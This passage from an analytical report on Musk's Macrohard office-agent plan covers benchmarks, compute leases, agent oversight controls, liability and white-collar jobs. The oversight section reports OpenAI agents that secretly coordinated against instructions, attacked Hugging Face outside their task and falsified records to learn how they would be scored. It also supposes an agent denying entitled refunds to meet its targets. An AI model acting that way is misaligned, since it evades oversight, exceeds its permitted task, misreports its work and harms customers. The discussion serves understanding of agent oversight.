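The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled yet. A win would only reopen the case in Delaware, where the investors would have to defend the substance of their claims for the first time and could cite the joint project.

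### Merger talk

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would make some of these questions moot. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, predicted after SpaceX published its prospectus that the two would combine in 2027. He cited Tesla's SpaceX shares and the Terafab plan as groundwork. Merger talk continued in December, when 함 wrote that foreign media had linked the showing of Groktimus to it. Neither company seems to have announced a deal, and one joint model is weak evidence that they will, since they can build such models without merging.

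If the two companies merged, a single company would own Grok, the fast system, the chips and the data, and would not need a contract to divide Macrohard's profits. Musk would no longer gain by moving value from one company to the other. But the two groups of shareholders would first have to agree on how many shares of one company equal a share of the other, and to do that they would have to judge how much of Macrohard belongs to Tesla. Because the terms are still open, each side could argue that it owns most of the project.

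A merger could also end the lawsuit without a ruling on xAI. In Delaware, shareholders who lose their shares in a merger generally lose the right to continue a derivative suit, because the claim belongs to the company and passes to its new owner. If SpaceX bought Tesla, it would control a claim against its own chief executive. The shareholders could still challenge the merger price as too low, for example by arguing that it left out the value of that claim.

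## Competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Macrohard was meant to take xAI into a business market where Grok's small audience mattered less. According to figures cited by Babu and Hu, ChatGPT had about 19 times as much traffic as Grok.com in January 2026, and Gemini had about six times as much. Consumers have little reason to leave a chatbot they like, but a company that pays for invoice processing can compare products by cost per invoice and error rate. When Patel asked Musk in February how xAI would catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in revenue, Musk said it would do so with the human emulator.

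Those traffic figures are outdated because they predate Grok Bot and several versions of Grok. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March. In the first quarter, SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, brought in about a third less than Twitter alone had made in the quarter before Musk took it over, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*. By the third quarter, the AI business's revenue had grown about ninefold to $7.6 billion, but probably about half of that was rent from Anthropic for using SpaceX's chips, so the growth is weak evidence that businesses want Grok.

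### What the rivals sell

OpenAI's current computer-use agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. It fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises calendars and checks that a new website's features work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It can also work in specialised scientific software. ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus plan or higher can use the model, though on the Enterprise plan an administrator has to switch it on first. Developers can buy it from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI charges them $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes.

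Anthropic began offering computer use to developers in October 2024, before OpenAI, Google or xAI. It now also sells Claude Cowork to subscribers. Cowork and OpenAI's Codex browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs for the user, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab and its collaborators. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the newest model as the company's most capable for technical work, including finance. Anthropic had to suspend access to an earlier version, Fable 5, temporarily, and a company using that model in place of clerks would have needed another supplier until access was restored.

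Google released a computer-use model to developers in October 2025, at first mainly for web browsers. Its newer Gemini 4 Argon can operate whole desktops. Developers can use Google's models through its API and cloud service.

Microsoft added computer use to Copilot Studio, its tool for building company agents, in April 2025. The agents click and type in websites and desktop programs, including ones without an API, which Musk also wanted the human emulator to operate. Microsoft has relied heavily on other companies' models, especially OpenAI's, but it already has contracts with many of the businesses that might buy an office agent.

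量子位 notes that most agents from OpenAI and Anthropic use the screenshot loop. Some can now send a batch of actions after each screenshot, which saves time when the next few steps are predictable.

### How OSWorld scores an agent

The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, which gives a model a written task and a virtual machine. The agent passes if a program confirms that the machine ended up in the right state. The original version has 361 tasks, according to Epoch AI, and the revised version is called OSWorld-Verified.

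Scores on OSWorld-Verified have risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces a ranking in which an early OpenAI computer-use model scored 31.3% in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026. But a typical task takes a person only about two minutes, so Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score as showing that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux, which few offices use on their desktop computers.

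XLANG Lab's replacement, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide, picks the right amount out of untidy receipts, traces the order through an email account and a bank account, and finds an employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the task partway through. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and ask about it. A simulated user answers, using only facts the researchers supplied.

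Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies, with some counting for more than others. Epoch AI explains that the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. An expense claim that is correct except for a missing receipt would earn most of the partial credit but no strict credit. An employer would care more about the strict score, because someone would still have to find the receipt.

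The table combines results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with others collected by Steel.dev.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Run by Snorkel AI |
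| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI, on tasks that need no internet |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Run by Google, on tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's authors |
| Grok | None | None | No published result |

These conditions differ too much for an exact ranking. Steel.dev lists another Snorkel AI run in which Opus 5's strict score was only 31.4%. One of the fairer comparisons is on the tasks that need no internet, where Opus 5 scored 70.2% and Astra 72.6%. Whichever model leads, the best strict scores have roughly doubled since the benchmark appeared in June.

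Opus 5 earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it failed, calculated from its two scores. A company would therefore have to check nearly finished work that looks much like finished work.

Nobody can compare SpaceX's computer-use agent with its rivals on this test because Grok is absent from it. On APEX-Agents, a different test of office agents, Grok 4.5 came seventh in July with 34.2%, according to Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*. That is a respectable score, but it measures Grok alone, while Macrohard's design would pair Grok with Tesla's fast system.

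### Could no other company do this?

In March, Musk claimed that no other company could yet do what Digital Optimus did. If he meant controlling a computer from live video, others had already done it. OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agent turned video into mouse and keyboard actions. In November 2025, Google DeepMind came closer to Musk's description with SIMA 2, which used Gemini to reason about a goal and played 3D games by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse.

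Musk's side can reply that these were research projects for games, and that the agents rivals sold for office work still stopped to look at a screenshot. The difference matters, because a screenshot agent would have struggled with the Diablo IV fights in which Groktimus appeared in December. *OSWorld 2.0* also lists acting on continuously changing screens among the abilities that agents most need to improve. If Tesla's model can do this on a $650 chip for any program, as Musk claims, it might be ahead of anything its rivals sell. But the public has seen it play only one game.

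The claim is much weaker for finishing office tasks. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified ranking lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% in an entry dated 8 March 2026, three days before Musk's post. Human testers scored about the same in the original OSWorld study. Digital Optimus still has no published score.

Faster control would also not fix most of the failures that *OSWorld 2.0* describes. The agents it tested, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were good at clicking and typing, but they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes.

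The paper distinguishes between a screen that changes while the agent is acting and a task that changes. The fast system's five seconds of video should help with screen changes, such as a notification sliding across. An email saying that the client has cancelled the order changes the task. The fast system might detect the email, but Grok would have to infer that the half-finished invoice is now wrong.

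Speed is also a smaller advantage than it was in March. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person needs a median of 96 minutes, although that figure covers a slightly different set of tasks. Astra is already more than twice as fast as that, though it does not always finish the task. An emulator would have to finish in 12 minutes to be eight times as fast as a person, which Ghori said was xAI's goal.

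Musk has a better argument on cost. Steel.dev gives approximate costs for seven runs of the full benchmark, three of which appear below, and a cost per task for an agent from the start-up Simular, another co-author of the benchmark. Dividing by the strict score gives the cost of each completed task:

| Worker | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
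| Claude Opus 4.7 | $36 | 13.9% | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25 | 13.0% | $196 |
| MiniMax M3, a Chinese model | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |
| Simular's Sai | $15.70 | 28.3% | $56 |
| A clerk at $25 an hour | $40 | All (assumed) | $40 |

Even the cheapest of these agents costs more per completed task than the clerk, and the table doesn't include the time people spend finding failures. Newer models may do better, and many of the tasks would need someone who earns more than $25 an hour. But an emulator that called a large model only occasionally could undercut all four agents if it completed enough of the tasks.

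Holo3, a small specialised model from the French start-up H Company, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April. Its full name, Holo3-35B-A3B, indicates that it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheap to run. The score supports Musk's idea that a small model can handle the clicking, but makes it less likely that only his companies can build one.

### Grok Code and the purchase of Cursor

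Macrohard was also meant to write software, and xAI was behind its competitors there too. In February, Musk promised that Grok's coding model would be "state of the art" within two or three months, which meant by about mid-May at the latest. xAI hired two people from the code-editor company Cursor in March. The next month, SpaceX said that it would work with Cursor and had secured the right to acquire the company.

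xAI's own staff had shown how far behind it was. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, even employees who liked to program with AI often used Anthropic's Claude. They could presumably have used Grok for nothing, so this is fairly strong evidence that Claude was better.

The deadline passed without a coding model that clearly led the field. The company released its main attempt, Grok 4.5, on 8 July after training it jointly with Cursor, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Constellation considered it equal to Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 came second on Mercor's coding test, APEX-SWE, with 51.2%, behind Claude Fable 5, and led the integration category. Musk's forecast was about two months too early, but the result was close to what he had promised.

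Rivals soon moved ahead again. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published results for 12 models on its own programming tasks. Grok 4.6 came fifth with 83%, behind Claude Opus 5 (92%), Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 (both 90%), and GPT-5.6 Sol (84%). The tasks were worth 63 points in total, so Grok was only about one point behind Sol and six behind Opus 5.

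Grok 4.5 was much cheaper than the models it competed with. It cost $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to Forkast, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. At these prices, reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $2.60 with Grok 4.5, $7.50 with Opus 4.8 and $15 with Fable 5. Customer service, where Musk wanted to start, may well suit a model that is slightly worse and much cheaper. A low list price can also mean the seller is accepting a smaller profit, or a loss, to win customers.

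SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor around 15 August for $60 billion, nearly a quarter of xAI's $250 billion valuation in February. The deal gave SpaceX a product that programmers already used, a team experienced in building one, and a route to business customers. The price is hard to reconcile with Musk's February prediction that people might stop bothering with code by the end of the year, unless he was mainly paying for the team and the customers.

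Musk addressed Cursor's staff at about that time. The Information, citing five unnamed insiders, reported that he said xAI had "fallen behind", unlike Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their markets. It characterised him as unused to losing. Pearl, who retells that report, adds that Musk praised Anthropic at the meeting and that 45 Cursor employees had left since April. These are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, but they fit what Musk had said publicly in March about rebuilding xAI.

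### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

By then, Anthropic was also renting computing capacity from SpaceX. In May 2026, it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a lower fee in the first two months. Over three years, that would have come to about $45 billion. Readers quoted the terms from SpaceX's prospectus in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum discussion started by cachecow.

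The agreement has grown since then. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which combines a *New York Times* report with company filings, says the two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which was due in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Google will pay $920 million a month until June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Together, the two rivals would pay SpaceX about $12 billion a quarter, well above the AI business's total third-quarter revenue.

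In February, Patel put Anthropic's revenue at $10 billion. The full lease alone would cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year. Unless investors cover most of the difference, the company must expect to sell several times as much AI work as it did then.

The lease does not prove that SpaceX has given up on Grok. xAI built its data centres unusually quickly, so it may have had more chips than it could use at the time. The rent also helps pay for new data centres, and in November SpaceX announced plans for $74 billion of them in Arizona and Texas. SpaceX had told investors in its prospectus that physical infrastructure would matter more than models, and the leases are good evidence that infrastructure is valuable.

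They are also a sign of weakness in the business that Macrohard was supposed to build. A company normally rents out a chip when the rent is more than it could earn by using the chip. SpaceX could have used this capacity to run office agents, but Anthropic could apparently earn more from it with Claude.

The *Times* reported on 23 November that Musk had told employees they were behind Anthropic, OpenAI and others in developing AI, and that renting out computing capacity would bring in more money than keeping it all for their own products. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said the money each chip earns matters most, not how the company's models score on benchmarks. He also said that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

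IT之家, citing internal messages seen by the *Times*, reports that in August Musk briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He asked some engineers to justify their use of expensive chips every week, and warned that anyone who wasted them while the company was behind could lose their job. The new name was probably meant to goad the engineers, so it is weaker evidence of a change in strategy than the contracts are.

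Some accounts of the report overstate how much the leases earn. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to renting out computing capacity. According to IT之家, that figure covers the whole AI division, which also sells subscriptions and advertising. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) calls it paradoxical that Musk's AI business earns enormous sums by supporting the competitors it wants to beat.

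Google's lease works out to about $8,400 per chip per month, a rough price for the computing that Macrohard would use. In the earlier example, where each emulator needs Grok 20% of the time and one chip can serve ten at once, a million emulators need 20,000 chips. Leasing out those chips at Google's price would bring in about $2 billion a year, more than the $1.65 billion it would cost to buy all the hardware in that example, including a million AI4s. Each emulator would have to earn about $170 a month to match the lost rent.

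The real cost may be lower because running Grok does not need the best chips in the best location. Musk said in early December that large clusters with fast connections were becoming more expensive to rent while small systems were getting cheaper. He then offered to rent Nvidia's GB300 servers from other companies to run Grok, leaving Colossus II mainly for training, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск терміново шукає потужні сервери NVIDIA для роботи штучного інтелекту Grok* (2026). SpaceX would then be renting chips from some companies while leasing its own to others. Renting would also suggest that Grok has enough users to strain the capacity SpaceX has kept for itself.

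SpaceX may get some of the leased capacity back. IT之家 reports that the initial terms of the Anthropic agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If the emulator worked well by then, SpaceX could reclaim chips for it. But Anthropic could also cancel, and SpaceX would then lose its largest source of AI revenue.

### Microsoft as a possible customer

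Microsoft, whose name Macrohard plays on, may also lease computing capacity from SpaceX's AI unit. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that the two discussed a lease in the summer of 2026. Neither company seems to have announced an agreement.

In May 2025, three months before Musk announced Macrohard, Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok 3 to customers of its Azure cloud service, and Musk appeared by video at its developer conference. Microsoft also sells access to GPT-6 Astra through Azure, so it can earn money from an office agent whichever company's model the customer prefers.

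Macrohard could become a customer of Microsoft. A human emulator works by operating existing programs, and in many offices those are Windows, Excel and Outlook. If each of a million emulators needed its own software licence at $20 a month, Microsoft could collect $240 million a year. Microsoft could also raise the emulators' running costs by charging more for a program that an agent uses all night than for one that a clerk uses during the day. SpaceX could avoid these fees by having its agents write replacements for Microsoft's programs, as Musk's original plan implies, but it would then have to persuade customers to switch.

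## Oversight, liability and jobs when agents run a company

A company that gave its work to Macrohard would have to decide how much of it people should still check. Musk has predicted that companies with people "in the loop" will lose to those without, but being "in the loop" can mean approving each action beforehand, reviewing a sample afterwards, or only setting goals for the agents.

### A thousand refunds a day

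Suppose a software company gets 1,000 refund requests a day, and a clerk used to spend five minutes on each. An agent now decides them and gets 1% wrong. A person needs a minute to check a decision and, to keep the example simple, always spots a mistake.

| What people do | Staff time per day | Mistakes stopped in time | Average time to find a fault that affects one refund a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
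| Decide every refund themselves | 83 hours | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Approve each of the agent's decisions | 17 hours | 10 a day | Same day |
| Review a random 5% the next day | 50 minutes | None | 20 days |
| Set goals only | Almost none | None | Unknown |

Moving from approval to sampling saves another 16 hours a day, but the company can no longer stop a mistake before the money is sent. Sampling is good at finding common faults, and within two or three days it would usually reveal one that affects ten refunds a day. A rare fault can go unnoticed for weeks, which is serious if it sends someone $50,000 instead of $50.

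If the company only sets goals, it also stops seeing individual cases. Suppose it tells the agent to keep refunds below 2% of sales and complaints below a set number. The agent could meet both targets by denying refunds to customers who are entitled to them but unlikely to complain. No person would have chosen that policy, and the monthly figures would look good.

Approval is weaker in practice than it appears in the table. A reviewer who sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one may soon start clicking Yes without reading. Many companies would therefore mix the methods, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds above $500 and check a sample of the rest.

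Musk's forecast is most convincing where a person must approve work before it can proceed, because the work has to wait. Reviewing a sample the next day delays nothing, so a company could keep people to do that and be only slightly slower than a rival with no human reviewers.

### An agent at someone else's desk

A company can also control an agent by giving it its own identity, limiting its permissions, logging its actions, capping its spending and keeping a way to stop it. An API makes most of this fairly simple. For example, an accounting program can issue the agent a key that lets it read invoices and draft payments but not send them. The program records every request made with that key, and an administrator can cancel the key without affecting anyone else. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for programmers,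 with an audit log that administrators can filter by agent.

An agent that works through a person's screen often signs in as that person. The accounting program then records the agent's payments as the employee's, and the agent can do anything the employee can. The company could create a separate account with fewer rights, but this may need another licence, and some old programs offer only crude control over permissions. A log of clicks is also harder to read than one with entries like "Pay invoice 4417, $1,250", because a click 612 pixels across and 440 down means nothing without a picture of the screen.

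The company behind Macrohard has published detailed controls for Grok Bot. Neither it nor Tesla seems to have published any for Groktimus.

According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, a Bot has no identity or credentials of its own. It acts as the employee who signed in, so it never has more access than that employee. This also lets the company trace each action to a named person, which helps establish who is responsible. But other programs may record the Bot's actions and the employee's under the same name, which makes it harder to tell which of them acted.

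Permissions are fairly loose within one employee's account because all of the employee's Bots share a computer and its logins. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. If an invoicing Bot has signed in to the bank, a research Bot on the same account can use that login too.

A second model, Auto Review, checks actions before they run. It lets most proceed and asks the user about the others. Users can switch it off unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan blocks this, and the block is off by default. Without it, some shared Bots run with no review in chats where nobody can answer a request for approval, according to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*. Auto Review is also a model, and the Center for AI Safety's experiment with an AI judge showed how much bad work such a checker can miss. xAI recommends combining it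 with controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as limits on which websites a Bot can reach.

Grok Bot's logs hold less detail about work done through the screen than about typed commands. Enterprise customers can record what their Bots do, though this too is off by default. The record keeps typed commands, with any passwords removed. For screen work, it keeps the number of actions and screenshots and the length of the session, but leaves out the screenshots, clicks and typed text. If a Bot paid the wrong supplier this way, the record would not show which button it had pressed. Privacy is a good reason to leave out screenshots, since a single one of a payroll program could expose everyone's salary, but a company that doesn't keep them will be unable to reconstruct a mistake.

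Grok Bot has no spending cap of its own, although limits on the customer's whole account apply. It can also buy things with a payment card the user has saved, which fills in at checkout without new approval each time. A company that wants a firm limit could give the Bot a card with a low limit set by the bank, which would apply even if the Bot misunderstood its instructions.

An Enterprise administrator can stop a Bot by shutting down its computer. This ends the current work but does not remove the employee's access or reverse anything the Bot has done. Stopping is also more likely to leave a task half finished when the agent works on a screen than when it uses an API, where a well-designed payment request either completes or fails. An agent that loses its computer between two clicks may have paid an invoice at the bank without marking it as paid in the accounts, and the next agent might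 pay it again.

None of these controls covers mistakes in the supplier's own software. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, had been copying customers' entire codebases to the company's storage, possibly including passwords. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. Customers could not have prevented this by watching the assistant's work, because the copying was not part of any task they had given it.

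### When groups of agents ignore instructions

The best evidence on what large groups of agents may do comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised this was outside their assigned task.

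The agents also organised themselves without being asked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs and the group developed its own management rules. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

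METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company should therefore keep its logs on a system that its agents cannot change. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, far too much for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A company that relied on reviewing samples could run into the same problem.

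The setting was unusual because the agents were doing cybersecurity work, many had impossible tasks, and some ran on an exceptionally persistent model that OpenAI had not released. An agent that enters invoices has less reason to disobey its instructions, and the incident did not involve Grok. But Musk's July 2025 plan also has hundreds of agents working until the result is judged excellent. If the judging is automatic, those agents too could gain more from learning how it works than from improving the program.

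### Who answers in court

People and companies are legally responsible for what an AI agent does, since the agent cannot be sued. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, excludes computer programs from this definition and treats them as tools of whoever uses them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it.

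Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. When he complained, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but they would probably also reject the argument if a company blamed its AI agents.

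The law is less settled on carelessness than on contracts. An employer generally has to pay when an employee carelessly harms someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not an employee, so a victim may have to prove that the company tested or supervised the agent badly, or that the software was defective. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. But only private individuals can claim compensation under it, so a business that lost money through an agent's mistake would have to rely on its contract. Software suppliers often cap their liability under such contracts at a year's fees.

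Companies run by agents would still have human directors in many places. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Directors may delegate the work, but they must make a good-faith effort to oversee it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

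By the same reasoning, a board that handed a software company to agents would need some way to hear about serious risks, such as leaks of customer data. Setting a profit target would probably not be enough. But the law doesn't require directors to approve every action, and plaintiffs have to show bad faith. That is difficult, so a board with a mediocre monitoring system would usually win.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already permits a company with no people in it. In his method, a person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write most of its rules, and adopts an agreement that binds it to follow the decisions of a software program. That person, the only owner, then withdraws. The LLC can still own property and sign contracts, so the software can act through it without being a legal person itself.

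The main obstacle is that many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the founder's agreement can override. He has also described a version in which two LLCs own each other, so neither runs out of members. Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that the legislatures did not intend it. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that such companies are possible but considers them dangerous, because they would have no human owner to punish and states that compete for company registrations would have little reason to ban them.

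No court seems to have decided the question. SpaceX would not need Bayern's method, because it could set up an ordinary wholly owned subsidiary, appoint one human director and staff it with agents. The greater risk for customers may be that such a subsidiary has very little money. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so if the subsidiary could not pay for the damage its agents caused, customers might have trouble collecting from SpaceX.

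### Pushed out by competition

Human directors may still lose control in practice if their competitors move faster by leaving decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across the economy without any AI system trying to seize power. They share Musk's premise that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind, but expect a much worse result than he does.

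They argue that economies serve people because companies need workers, and wages give people money to spend on what they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, they say, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what those people need. Strikes lose force because employers can run more agents. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

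Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might stay comfortable, through shares or government payments, while losing their influence over the economy. In a worse outcome they describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies also notice what is happening and respond by organising, striking and passing laws. He thinks serious conflict could begin well before AI reaches the expected level, because people expect it to get there. The future would then be less predictable than a steady decline, though not necessarily safer. Meta paused the recording of its employees' computers after many employees objected, which is a small example of such resistance.

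Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, so resistance becomes harder as more people lose their jobs. This seems plausible for a company as rich as SpaceX. But large companies may not all push in the same direction, because many sell to consumers who need wages.

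A company whose agents are ten times as fast as people loses little speed by leaving 1% of the work to humans, which also weakens the premise about competition. That much oversight could survive in a competitive market, especially if insurers or large customers demanded it. Companies where people still approve every action would face much more pressure to reduce oversight.

### White-collar jobs

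Recent American figures are consistent with AI reducing office hiring, but they do not prove it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

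The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because companies never hired them. SpaceXSI similarly estimated that Grok Bot had saved it from hiring 200 people for its own support team. Layoff figures do not include this effect.

The report also lists other possible causes, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI agents are unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline, because in April 2023 AI could draft an email but could do very little office work without help.

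Entry-level jobs provide somewhat better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. A general slowdown would not easily explain that difference, but unusually heavy pandemic hiring by technology companies, which also use a lot of AI, might. If AI is the cause, companies may later run short of experienced people who can judge an agent's work, since today's reviewers learned by doing the routine tasks that agents now take over.

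By contrast, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports from more recent figures that finance and professional services, two fields considered vulnerable to AI, led a rise in job openings in October. The overall openings rate reached 4.6%, its highest since May 2024. These figures cover only one month. Hiring did not pick up, so companies may have advertised jobs they had not yet filled.

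*Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Office and administrative support, where Musk's emulator would start, is among the declining fields. Many of the growing jobs are in healthcare and construction, which a former invoice clerk can't easily move into.

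### Musk's promise of abundance

Musk expects much larger changes. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that the idea of a human economy would seem "very quaint in retrospect", as Fortune (2025) reported, and wondered what purpose people would have once machines did all the work. He has also promised a "universal high income" and said that work will become optional.

Some economists doubt that AI will make society so rich. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year, calculated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying two estimates: companies would profitably automate 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.

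Agents have improved so much since then that 4.6% now looks far too low. If the share were 40% and AI halved the cost of those tasks, the same multiplication would give a 20% gain, which is very large but would not make work optional. The method also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which Musk would probably count among the main benefits. Physical robots could add much more.

If wages shrink, income goes instead to the owners of the agents, chips and power stations, and a universal high income would require governments to tax those owners and pay everyone else. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on such payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. He would use the revenue from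 AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A human emulator confined to a computer could do little of the hands-on care, although Musk expects his physical robots to be able to do it eventually.
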